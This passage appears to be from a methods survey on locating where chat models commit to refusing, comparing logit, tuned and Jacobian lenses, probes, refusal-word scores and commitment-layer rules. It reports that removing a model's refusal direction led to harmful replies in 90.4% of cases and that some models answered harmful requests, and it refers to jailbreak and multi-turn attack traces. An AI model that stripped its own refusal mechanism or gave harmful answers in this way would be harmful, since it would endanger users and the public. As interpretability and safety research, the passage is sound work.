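The Jacobian lens predicts the next token poorly. In most layers of Sonnet 4.5, its readings were further from the model's next-token distribution than the logit lens's were. But it did best on the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, beating the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on the other four. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction from either of the other lenses.

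Researchers can also compute a refusal margin with the Jacobian lens, but that margin doesn't estimate the odds that the reply will open with "Sorry" rather than "Sure". A researcher interested in the first word can restrict the average to $t' = t$, which leaves out later positions and brings the lens closer to the logit lens. If "illegal" ranks high only when the average includes later positions, the state probably relates to what the model will say after its opening.

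### The layers where it is useful

In Sonnet 4.5, the useful range runs from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers, so each boundary is accurate to roughly four percentage points. In a 32-layer model, the same range would be layers 12 to 29, but the range should be measured separately for each model.

Several statistics change near those boundaries. In the first third of the layers, the lens's top words almost never include the model's next token and don't persist from one position to the next, and its scores are close to random noise. All three measures rise around layer 38. In the last few layers, the lens predicts the next token much more accurately and its top words again change from position to position, as the readout switches from concepts to the word the model is about to produce.

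The early noise could mean that early states contain little that the model could put into words, or that the lens cannot read them. In one experiment that didn't use the lens, researchers blended the input embeddings of two country names in different proportions, then measured where the resulting state lay between the two unblended ones. In early layers, the state moved smoothly with the proportions. From around layer 38 on, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Something in the model does change at that depth, but the result doesn't show that earlier layers hold no readable concepts. The absence of a danger word from the lens output at layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented the danger.

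Within the useful range, the vocabulary still limits what can appear. Each direction belongs to one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a concept with no single-token name may not show up at all. The ranked list also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Illegal", "weapon" and "fictional" could come from a request for a weapon or from a question about a crime novel. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases and report that some readouts remain unintelligible.

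A model can also use information without relying on these directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Sonnet 4.5's states, the model named the wrong language for a Spanish passage but still continued the text in fluent Spanish when asked. They suggest that well-practised computations can bypass the directions their lens finds. Refusing an obviously harmful request may be one such computation, because companies train it heavily, so the model may still refuse when the lens shows no danger words.

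### What the averaging hides

The Jacobian lens approximates all the later layers with one linear map, which may fit refusal poorly. Suppose a coordinate $x$ measures harm, with a value of −1 at nine positions out of ten and 9 at the tenth, and a later layer adds $\max(0, x)$ to a refusal coordinate. At the harmful position, the layer adds 9. The derivative is 1 there and 0 at the other positions, so the lens uses the average, 0.1, and estimates the addition as only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. A straight line fitted to the same data, with a slope and an offset of 0.9, would give exactly 9. Ordinary text contains few requests that a model would refuse, so a lens built on it may underestimate the effect of mechanisms that operate only on such requests.

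Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse this gap. They use a result known as Stein's identity to show that, if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the slope of the best-fitting linear map:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Here $f$ maps a layer's state to the average of the present and future final states. In practice, two errors remain because no linear map can reproduce a curved function and real states are not Gaussian, as with the two clusters in the example. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which may be one reason the early readings are noisy.

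The proof treats the final state as a function of one intermediate state. In a transformer, the final state also depends on the states at other positions, which may be correlated with that one. If "weapon" usually appears with "build" in requests, a regression can attribute to the state at "weapon" an effect that comes from "build". The derivative avoids this error because it holds the other positions fixed. A regression and an averaged Jacobian could therefore disagree even when the states are Gaussian.

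Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total size of the derivatives. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, while others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions made it better at finding intermediate concepts. They then tried to separate the lens's next-word predictions from its concept readings by keeping or removing the derivatives that link a position to itself. The two abilities improved and worsened together, so restricting the average to $t' = t$ may not isolate the first word cleanly.

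### A replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tested the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda's group built it from 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each because their states were unusually large. (Massive activations, described earlier, also tend to occur at the start of a text.)

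The replication supported the main claims, but its results were weaker and less tidy. Swapping concepts changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only slightly. The useful layers formed two or three overlapping bands instead of one. Tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words worked, while tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures could come from the group's own errors or from a less capable model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The apparent effect of swapping the intermediate concept could therefore have come from related words, such as "France" and "Paris", having similar directions.

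Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Nanda also points out that versions restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the original tests, so most of the measured gain came from including later positions. A Jacobian lens may not add much for someone who only wants to know the first word of a reply.

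The Qwen experiments also show how much the readout depends on the vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These tokens ranked high after ambiguous sentences, and in chat data they were most active at newlines. Qwen's chat template ends in a newline, so these phrases could rank high at the last prompt position for reasons unrelated to refusal. An English-only word list would also miss any danger words that the model represents in Chinese.

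### Counting danger words before the reply

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) use the Jacobian lens to measure whether a model recognizes danger before it writes anything. They built a lens for each model from 100 prompts and applied it at the last prompt position. At every layer, they counted how many of the 100 highest-ranking tokens belonged to fixed lists in English, Chinese and Russian. The safety list has 170 entries, such as "unsafe", "illegal", "cannot" and "apologize". The compliance list has 47, including "sure", "here", "step" and "guide". Four other lists cover evasion, softening, hedging and specific harms.

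The harmful set contained 313 prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests. The 320 controls came from XSTest and OKTest, collections of harmless questions that sound alarming. For each list $g$, the researchers added up the counts over all layers to get a total $T_g$ for each prompt and computed

$$\mathrm{AUC}_g = P\big[T_g(\text{harmful}) > T_g(\text{harmless})\big],$$

the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher total than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means no separation. The researchers also had each model answer the prompts, scored the replies for harm with StrongREJECT's grader, and identified refusals from their opening phrases:

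| Model | Safety-word AUC | Compliance-word AUC | Harmful replies | Refusals, harmful prompts | Refusals, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.662 | 2.2% | 95.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.242 | 6.7% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.497 | 4.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.503 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.597 | 20.4% | 38.3% | 4.1% |
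| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.838 | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The separation between harmful prompts and controls is strong in every model except the one without a refusal direction. In the ordinary Qwen3-4B, safety words filled about 13 of the top 100 places per layer on harmful prompts and 2 on the controls. The controls also contain alarming vocabulary, so individual words alone don't explain the difference.

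A high safety score doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. Qwen3-1.7B separated most harmful prompts from the controls but still gave harmful replies to a fifth of them. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which had extra safety training, had one of the highest safety scores but a harmful-reply rate of 34.5%. That rate may be too high. The model's training penalized unnecessary refusals, and it responds to dangerous questions by calling the request illegal and then suggesting an alternative. The phrase matcher missed all of these refusals, and the grader may have scored some of the safe alternatives as harmful. The size of the gap between recognizing harmful prompts and responding safely remains uncertain without a check of the replies.

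Prosvirnin and colleagues interpret the low safety score of the model without a refusal direction as a loss of danger recognition. However, their safety list mixes words for danger, such as "unsafe", with words of refusal, such as "cannot" and "apologize". Removing the refusal direction could suppress the refusal words while leaving the model able to recognize harmful requests, which would fit the earlier evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Scoring the two kinds of word separately would help show whether the model still recognizes harm, as would a probe trained to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts.

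The compliance list has a similar weakness. Gemma 2 9B had more compliance words on harmful prompts than on the controls, yet it refused 95.8% of the harmful prompts. The researchers attribute this to polite refusals, which often offer to "provide" something else.

They also tested compressed versions of each model and recommend holding back a compressed model if its internal scores get worse. With 8-bit weights, the safety score moved by at most 0.011. With 4-bit weights, a combined safety and compliance score fell by 0.088 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.052 for Qwen3-4B and 0.044 for Qwen3-8B. Yet none of the three 4-bit models gave more harmful replies, and all three refused slightly more often. The drop may reveal a weakness that other attacks would exploit, but these results don't show that it predicts worse behaviour.

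The total score over all layers is too coarse for a layer-by-layer trace. It includes the noisy early layers and the last ones, where "cannot" may rank high simply because the model is about to write it. Prosvirnin and colleagues also compute the score for each layer, which is more informative here because it shows where danger words separate the two sets of prompts, though it doesn't show which layers cause a refusal.

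### Training a probe to forecast refusal

A linear probe doesn't depend on any particular word, and its training labels determine what it measures. To label the training prompts for their refusal probe, Howard and colleagues had each model answer them under greedy decoding and used a separate classifier to mark the refusals. The labels therefore recorded whether the model refused, not whether the prompt was harmful.

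The researchers used the probe to preserve refusals when a model samples its replies at high temperature. If the probe's score for refusal is above an upper threshold, the software returns the greedy reply. If the score is below a lower threshold, sampling starts at once. Between the two, the software generates a greedy reply and checks whether it begins like a known refusal. The researchers set both thresholds on separate data. They required that at least 98% of the replies above the upper threshold that the text check alone would have missed be real refusals, and that at most 0.5% of refusals fall below the lower threshold and skip the check.

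Across seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the text check alone increased the median response time for answered requests by 2.2% to 4.3%. With the probe, the increase was at most 0.5%, and the system sorted prompts about as accurately. This suggests that for a typical answered request, the model's state at the end of the prompt was enough to predict the outcome before the model generated a word.

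The label matters because a probe for harmfulness can work as intended and still predict refusal poorly. Howard and colleagues also tested two methods that screen prompts for harmfulness, one of which reads the model's own state at the last prompt position. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests, these methods treated up to 77% of the prompts that a model would have answered as if it were going to refuse them, and sent them to greedy decoding. The text check left at least 98.1% of such prompts alone.

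A common measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUROC (the same statistic as the AUC above), which here is the chance that a random refused prompt scores higher than a random answered one. It can overstate the probe's practical performance. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 1,000 requests, and a probe flags 9 of them along with 5% of the others. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of the flagged requests end in a refusal. A threshold based on precision, like the upper one above, controls this percentage directly.

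Probes also overfit easily. With 4,096 coordinates and an offset, a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 prompts. Its accuracy must therefore be measured on new prompts, separated from the training prompts as strictly as for a tuned lens. Training a second probe on shuffled labels is another useful check, because its accuracy on new prompts should be about 0.5.

### Why early decodability is not commitment

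A probe may succeed at a very early layer for a simple reason. Before the first layer, the vector at the last prompt position is the same for every request, since it comes from the same template token, so a probe there can do no better than chance. The first attention step then adds information from the earlier tokens. Leaving out normalization and the MLP, a probe $w$ applied to that addition gives

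$$w^\top \sum_i \alpha_i V x_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w^\top V x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the starting vector of token $i$, $\alpha_i$ is its attention weight, and $V$ is the matrix that attention applies to it (for a single head). The result is a weighted sum of one score per token, much like a filter that counts suspicious words. Such a probe can tell questions about malware from questions about poison without any representation of what the user wants.

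If a trained probe's score reflects only a prompt's topic, it doesn't show whether the model will refuse or comply, because that depends on how later layers use the information. Like a tuned lens that has learned harmful vocabulary, the probe would fail on jailbreaks and on harmless questions with alarming words. If its accuracy on these prompts rises only at layer 14, any success at earlier layers probably came from detecting the topic.

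### Choosing a readout

| Question asked | Readout to use | Training needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which words would rank highest if the remaining layers added nothing? | Logit lens | None | Treating unreadable early layers as evidence that the model has no preference |
| How well does this layer predict the first word of the reply? | Tuned lens | One affine map per layer, fitted to the model's outputs | Mistaking a predictable outcome, or the refusal rate in the training data, for a refusal already present in the layer |
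| Which concepts could the model put into words, now or later? | Jacobian lens | Average derivatives from about 10 to 1,000 prompts, without labels | Taking a high-ranking word for the next word, or a missing word for a missing concept |
| Do danger words separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound alarming? | Counts of listed words in a Jacobian lens | A Jacobian lens and fixed word lists | Mixing words for danger with words of refusal |
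| Can a classifier tell from this layer that a request is harmful? | Linear probe | Prompts labelled harmful or harmless | Assuming that the model will refuse whatever the probe flags |
| Will the model refuse, in whatever words? | Linear probe | Prompts labelled by the model's own replies | Taking early success, which may come from topic words, for a commitment to refuse |

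## Scoring refusal and naming the commitment layer

Each lens gives every vocabulary token a score at every layer. To turn these scores into a statement such as "the model commits to refusing at layer 15", a researcher has to choose which tokens stand for refusal, how to combine their scores, and what rule to use for picking the layer. Different choices can shift the resulting layer by more than half the model's depth.

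### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the probability of one opening token. Epifantsev and colleagues plot the probability of "I" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Probabilities are easy to read, but they hide differences near zero. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), which adds up the probabilities of openers such as "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" to detect toxic prompts, notes that the total can be quite low and still differ hugely between toxic and harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues use the log-odds of the total instead:

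$$\log\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}, \qquad P_R = \sum_{r \in R} p(r),$$

where $R$ is a set of refusal tokens that they chose separately for each model family. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 barely shows on a plot of probabilities, but it adds 2.3 to the log-odds. Both scores compare refusal with the whole rest of the vocabulary. At an early layer where unrelated words lead, they are low even if the layer favours refusal over compliance.

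A difference between two logits avoids that problem. Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, subtracted the logit of "Sure" from the logit of "Sorry" at the last prompt position of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their 32 prompts all had the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object, which was harmful in half of the prompts (such as "bomb") and harmless in the rest (such as "pie"). The difference separated the two groups cleanly. However, this model nearly always opens a refusal with "I cannot" or "I apologize", not "Sorry". The "Sorry" logit still rose and fell with refusal, so it could distinguish the two groups at the last layer. It is weaker evidence about the layer at which refusal overtakes compliance, because "Sorry" may overtake "Sure" several layers before or after "I" does.

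Word lists cover more than one way of refusing. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compare a refusal list $R$ with a compliance list $C$:

$$m_\ell = \log\sum_{r \in R} e^{z_{\ell,r}} - \log\sum_{c \in C} e^{z_{\ell,c}} .$$

This refusal margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the two lists' total probabilities. When each list has one token, it equals the earlier "Sorry" minus "Sure" difference.

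Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, average the ten highest logits in each list before subtracting. They subtract refusal from compliance, but the figures below reverse the sign to match the formula above. The two methods can even give margins with opposite signs. Suppose one of ten refusal tokens has a logit of 10 and the other nine have 0, while all ten compliance tokens have 2. The refusal list is then 298 times as probable, a margin of 5.7. But the averages are 1 and 2, so the averaged margin is −1. Averaging lowers the score of a list in which one word has most of the probability, and many models open nearly all their refusals with the same word.

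Subtracting one list from the other is still worthwhile. Park and colleagues tracked the score during generation and found that the two lists' averages rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979. Most of the movement in either list alone was therefore unrelated to refusal.

Finally, a researcher can let the model reply and then look up how the words in its reply ranked at each layer. Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that all began "I'm sorry, but I". At the position that predicts "sorry", the word first reached the top rank at block 22 or 23 of 28. They also traced the first token of the refusing clause, such as "cannot". This method does not require guessing the wording in advance, but it does not track the answer the model did not write. The text already contains "I'm" when the model predicts "sorry", so the word's rank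 partly reflects how that phrase usually continues. Howard and colleagues note that their result does not identify a causal decision point.

At the last block, the first token of the refusing clause ranked highest in only 15 of the 17 refusals. Plain greedy decoding always picks the highest-ranked token, so the count should have been 17. Rounding, or a setting such as a repetition penalty, could explain the other two. The last-layer check is worth running at every position a trace uses, not just at the end of the prompt.

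### Validating an opening token

The tokens should come from the model's own replies. Averaging first-token probabilities over many prompts is a quick way to find candidates. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, does this for harmful and harmless requests. "I" typically opened the refusals, while "Here" had the highest average probability on harmless requests, at 0.26. But the harmful requests in such a comparison include some that the model answers, so it is better to sort replies by whether the model refused or complied. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not refuse 37.3% of the harmful prompts.

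Epifantsev and colleagues did this for their WMDP study. They pooled all sampled replies and counted how often the chosen token came first. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Model | Token | Refusals that open with it | Other answers that open with it | Replies opening with it that are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% | 1.7% | about 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% | 0.8% | about 60% |

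Qwen refused in only 375 of 29,344 replies. Its tokens opened about 354 refusals and about 232 other answers, so about two in five replies that began with them were not refusals. The first two percentages look almost equally good for both models and don't show this difference, so a validation should report all three.

Some of the 99.5% may also come from the labelling. Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't". This search would have counted a refusal without such a phrase as an answer, and it was bound to favour refusals that contain "I". A judge model that reads the whole reply would give a more independent test.

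"I" works as a marker of refusal for Llama on these questions because its other answers mostly begin differently, 31.2% of them with "The" and 28.2% with "To". It would fail for a model that often begins its answers with "I can help". Suppose a model opens 99% of its refusals and 40% of its other answers with "I", and refuses 10% of requests. Then only 22% of the replies that open with "I" are refusals, and a rising curve for "I" could equally be a sign of compliance. The second token may not distinguish the two either, because Llama's tokenizer splits "I can't" into "I", "can" and an apostrophe with "t", so "I can help" and "I can't help" share their first two tokens.

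Howard and colleagues met this problem when they built lists of refusal openings. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the replies that began with it were refusals, and they checked the ones they kept on separate prompts. "I can help" failed, although some Gemma refusals begin with an offer of help and decline in a later sentence. Such replies were rare (31 of 8,512 greedy refusals across seven models). Of the 715 refusals that their detector missed, far more began with a deflection such as "I understand you're looking for" (263) or an objection to the request (188). Li and colleagues also have a category for prefaces that delay an explicit refusal. A score based on the first token will miss most refusals that open in these ways.

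Tracing different kinds of refusal may require different tokens, even within one model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B almost always begins "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" when it declines for lack of knowledge. The researchers trained a probe to separate these refusals from wrong answers and projected its direction onto the vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". A trace of "Sorry" would have shown little about these refusals, and "As" might be just as uninformative when the same model refuses to help with a weapon.

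*First Token Matters* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose late layers favour "Okay" (probability 0.55 at the last layer) and suppress "I" and "Sorry", whether or not the model eventually refuses. Weng and colleagues instead take their reading just before the first token of the visible answer.

### Spaces, phrases and common pieces

"Sorry", "sorry" and their versions with a leading space are usually separate tokens, so the safest method is to copy the token ID from a real refusal. A score that adds up all the variants measures something slightly different, because a middle layer may give a high score to a form of the word that could never begin a response.

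A phrase of several tokens should be scored by the probability of the whole sequence. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* appends "I can't" to the prompt and sums the log probabilities of its three tokens, each given the ones before it. It combines the scores for two versions of the phrase, because the straight and curly apostrophes belong to different tokens. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals in the labelled data, but its probability separated refused from answered prompts only moderately, with an AUROC of 0.764.

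*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds up the probabilities of standard refusal phrases, including non-English ones such as "Samahani", and notes that this sum favours short phrases. A two-token phrase with a probability of 0.5 at each step has an overall probability of 0.25, while a six-token phrase with 0.7 at each step has only 0.12. The paper therefore also divides each phrase's log probability by its length and keeps the highest result. This can overrate long stock phrases, because their later tokens are nearly certain once the phrase has begun. A six-token phrase that starts with a probability of 0.01 and continues at 0.99 has a geometric mean of 0.46 per token, close to the two-token phrase's 0.5, although the model is 26 times less likely to write it.

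A lens reading at one position cannot score an ordered phrase, so Park and colleagues break their phrases into tokens. Their lists have 26 refusal entries, from "I can't" to "dangerous", and 21 compliance entries, such as "Sure", "Step 1" and "You can". They tokenize each entry with and without a leading space and include all the resulting tokens. Depending on the tokenizer, this gives 36 to 51 refusal tokens and 40 to 52 compliance tokens. They acknowledge that the lists therefore include digits and common word pieces. With the Llama tokenizer, the piece "can" is in both lists because it comes from both "I can't" and "You can". "The", the most common opening of Llama's other answers on WMDP, is in neither list. Park and colleagues recommend that future work remove digits, spaced variants and single tokens in turn to see whether a few pieces dominate the score.

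Changing the lists can shift the average margin enough to change whether it favors refusal or compliance. Park and colleagues tried five versions on Llama-3.1-8B with 60 harmful prompts, each at the end of a multi-turn attack. At the last prompt position, the average margin was −1.55 with the original lists, −4.00 with extra compliance words, 0.43 with extra refusal words and 2.61 with a minimal set of five entries. The ranking of prompts by how close they were to refusal stayed largely the same. Across the versions, the chance that a failed attack had a higher refusal margin than a successful one was between 0.960 and 0.971, though this estimate is rough because few attacks succeeded.

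The original lists favoured compliance at this position in all 12 combinations of model and attack that Park and colleagues tested, including two in which 95% of the attacks failed. A rule that required a positive margin would have found no refusal in the average trace. But harmless requests in the same attack format had an even lower refusal margin in every combination, so the useful measure is the difference between the margins for harmful and harmless requests. For Llama under the multi-turn attack, the average margins were −1.45 for harmful requests and −6.38 for harmless ones.

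### One trace and four commitment layers

Once a score is fixed, a rule has to turn the layer trajectory into a single number. Take an invented model with eight layers and one prompt that it refuses:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal margin | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Rank of the refusal token | 900 | 410 | 620 | 85 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

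Four reasonable rules give four answers:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| First positive margin | 2 |
| Positive margin from here on | 4 |
| Margin of at least 2 from here on | 6 |
| Refusal token ranked first from here on | 7 |

A paper could thus use the same numbers to report that this model commits to refusing after a quarter of its layers or only near the end, depending on the rule for choosing the commitment layer. Readers need to know that rule to interpret the reported layer.

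The "first positive" rule is the weakest because it ignores everything that comes later. In the example, layer 3 reverses the lead at layer 2. If the sign at each layer were a coin flip, this rule would name layer 1 or 2 three times out of four. Positive margins all the way from layer 4 to layer 8 would happen by chance only once in 32 traces. (Real layers are not independent, so harmless prompts give a better estimate of how often each rule raises a false alarm.)

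The other three rules require the criterion to hold through the last layer, which is what commitment layer means here. With a threshold $\theta$,

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : m_k \ge \theta \ \text{for all}\ k \ge \ell\}.$$

The same formula finds a commitment to comply if the sign of the margin is reversed. The rule depends heavily on the end of the trace. If the margin at layer 8 were 1.9 instead of 2.8, no layer would qualify as the commitment layer, even though the margins at layers 6 and 7 exceed the threshold of 2. A double-normalization error at the last layer could have this effect.

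Park and colleagues test a compromise on the tokens of a response, requiring the criterion to hold for a fixed number of steps in a row. The same rule works for layers. In the example, requiring two positive layers in a row would give layer 4. A dip at the end doesn't change the result, but the rule can also give a commitment layer for a trace that ends on the side of compliance.

The rules measure different things, so none of them is correct for every purpose. A positive margin means that refusal words score higher than compliance words, but both may still rank low in the vocabulary. At layer 4, for example, the refusal token ranks only 85th. The first-rank rule requires the refusal token to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. A model that divides its refusals between "I" and "As" can meet this rule late, because each token takes probability from the other.

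The zero point also affects which layer is picked. Suppose harmless prompts have an average margin of 0.5 at every layer. Subtracting that average leaves margins of −0.9, −0.2, −0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 2.3. The first positive layer moves from 2 to 4, and the layer picked by the rule with a threshold of 2 moves from 6 to 7.

### Reporting a commitment layer

Researchers should fix the tokens, the formula and the rule before looking at the traces of interest. With four rules and several word lists to choose from, a researcher who decides afterwards can obtain almost any layer. Making these choices on one set of prompts and reporting results on another solves this. If a threshold was hard to choose, results for two or three values show how much the reported layer depends on it.

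Harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in length and format, as the prompts about bombs and pies in *Refusal mechanisms* do. For jailbreak traces, the harmless request should go inside the same jailbreak text as the harmful one. The rule for identifying the commitment layer should then be applied to the harmless prompts too. If it gives a commitment to refuse for a third of the harmless requests that the model goes on to answer, its results on harmful requests deserve little trust.

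Word lists also need a control. Weng and colleagues compare how strongly a model's MLP parts raise the words on the refusal list with how strongly they raise those on 16 matched control lists. The ratio was 1.10 in base models, which raised the refusal list only slightly more than the controls, and 4.20 in their chat versions.

The commitment layer should be calculated for each prompt before averaging. If the margin jumps from −1 to 3 at layer 3 for one prompt and at layer 7 for another, the average margin is 1 from layer 3 and 3 from layer 7. The average is positive from layer 3 onward, which matches only the first prompt's commitment layer. When many prompts jump at different layers, the average rises smoothly even though no single trace does. Epifantsev and colleagues' curves are averages over groups of questions, so the gradual rise they report may not be gradual for any one question.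 The median and interquartile range of the per-prompt commitment layers, or a histogram of them, would show how much they vary.

Each prompt also needs more than one reply. The state at the last prompt position doesn't depend on the reply that follows, so a rule gives a single commitment layer even for a prompt that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Epifantsev and colleagues sampled ten replies per question from Llama and grouped the questions into those with zero, one to five, and six to ten refusals. A greedy reply should accompany the samples because its first token is the one that the last layer ranks first.

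Sampling also changes the wording of refusals. Howard and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. The share of refusals with a conventional opening was 75.8% at a temperature of 1 and 51.1% at a temperature of 2. A token validated only on greedy replies may therefore miss many sampled refusals.

To compare models, researchers should give depth as a fraction along with the layer number, because layer 16 is halfway through a 32-layer model but 57% of the way through a 28-layer one. They should also state how they calculate the fraction. Weng and colleagues count layers from 0 and divide by the number of layers minus one, which puts the fourth of eight layers at 0.43, while dividing 4 by 8 gives 0.50.

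Some prompts will never meet the criterion, so "no commitment" has to be an allowed result. Leaving these prompts out makes commitment look earlier than it is. For example, if 30 prompts out of 100 commit at layer 12, 30 at layer 20 and 40 never, the average among those that commit is layer 16. If the other 40 count as later than the last layer, the median over all 100 is layer 20. Park and colleagues similarly put responses that never cross into refusal last in their ranking. The number of prompts without a commitment is also informative. If the model refused most of those 40 prompts, the chosen tokens probably missed its wording. If it answered them, "no commitment" was the correct result.

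## What published traces of refusal have found

Researchers have traced refusal in several open-weight chat models, and the layers they report range from a third of the way through the model to the last one. Much of this spread comes from measuring different things.

### Emotional words in the middle layers

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe an ordinary refusal in three stages. Early layers detect a malicious request, middle layers associate it with negative emotion, and late layers turn that association into the opening of a refusal. They tested models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last prompt position.

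To test the first stage, they trained two simple classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to tell malicious requests from normal ones using each layer's states. The malicious requests came from three public benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy was close to 80% after the first layer and above 95% a few layers later. Base models did about as well as their chat versions, so refusal training cannot be what makes the two kinds of request distinguishable.

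Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining. But their classifiers may have relied on simpler differences in topic and style between requests from a safety benchmark and questions written by GPT-4. A later result on Qwen2.5-7B supports this explanation. Howard and colleagues trained a linear readout to recognize ten categories of harmful request, such as violence and privacy violations. It reached an average AUROC of 0.903 after the first layer, compared with 0.937 at the best layer. As with the earlier probes, the vocabulary of the request was probably enough to recognize the category.

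Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to study the later stages. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the top words in the first layers were meaningless. From about layer 16 to layer 24, they expressed positive emotion on normal requests and negative emotion on malicious ones. After that, the top words were those that begin answers and refusals. The base version of the model gave formatting words such as "answer" for both kinds of request instead of emotional words.

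They also measured how similar the top words were across requests:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in T_\ell} \frac{f_\ell(t)}{N},$$

where $f_\ell(t)$ is the number of requests, out of $N$, for which token $t$ is among the top $k$ at layer $\ell$, and $T_\ell$ contains the $k$ tokens that appear there most often. With $k = 5$, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.52 at layer 16 and 0.77 at layer 23 on malicious requests. At layer 23, each of the five most common words therefore appeared in the top five for 77% of the requests on average.

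A high score means that many requests produce the same words, which could also happen if the layer favours those words on every prompt. This is less likely because normal requests produce different words. The evidence linking the score to behaviour is weaker. Across seven chat models, those with higher average scores tended to answer a smaller share of malicious requests (correlation −0.516), but with so few models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Mistral-7B v0.1 went against the trend, scoring higher than Vicuna-7B (0.41 against 0.25) but answering more of the malicious requests (39% against 11%).

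The emotional labels also depend on how the researchers read the words, and a test with shuffled lists could check their reading. Their formula for the lens is a linear map from states to logits and doesn't include the final normalization. If they also left it out of the computation, some of the top words could be different.

### When "sorry" takes the lead in Qwen2.5-7B

The 17 refusals that Howard and colleagues traced (see the previous section) all begin "I'm sorry, but I". The model has 28 blocks, numbered from 0. "Sorry" did not rank first in any of the refusals until block 22, where it ranked first in 14. By block 23, it had ranked first in all 17.

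The first token of the refusing clause, such as "cannot", was less regular. It ranked first in 10 of the 17 refusals at block 22. In nine of the ten refusals plotted individually, it first reached first place between blocks 19 and 27. Several refusing words fit at that point in the sentence, and any of them could rank first, which may explain the wider range.

The token position matters because the model had already written "I'm" when it predicted "sorry". Two tokens earlier, at the last prompt position, it had to choose between "I" and an opening such as "Here" or "To". It began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful JailbreakBench prompts with the same words, so much of the choice to refuse may already have happened at that earlier position. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) make the general point in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model without written reasoning must decide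 whether to refuse before its first response token.

Howard and colleagues have evidence for this in the same model. Their probe at the last prompt position predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.993 on validation prompts. The probe also reads block 22, but they chose that block because it gave the lowest validation loss, and much earlier blocks might have worked nearly as well. The matching block numbers therefore don't show that refusal is determined at block 22, and Howard and colleagues don't claim this.

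Block 22 may not be specific to refusal. In Rana's experiment with the same model and lens, ordinary one-word answers such as "Paris" also emerged only from layer 22 on. "Sorry" may take the lead there only because that is where any next word starts to be readable with the logit lens in this model. One could test this by beginning replies to harmless requests with "I'm" and tracing the next word, for instance "happy". If that word also takes the lead at block 22 or 23, we can learn little about refusal from the depth.

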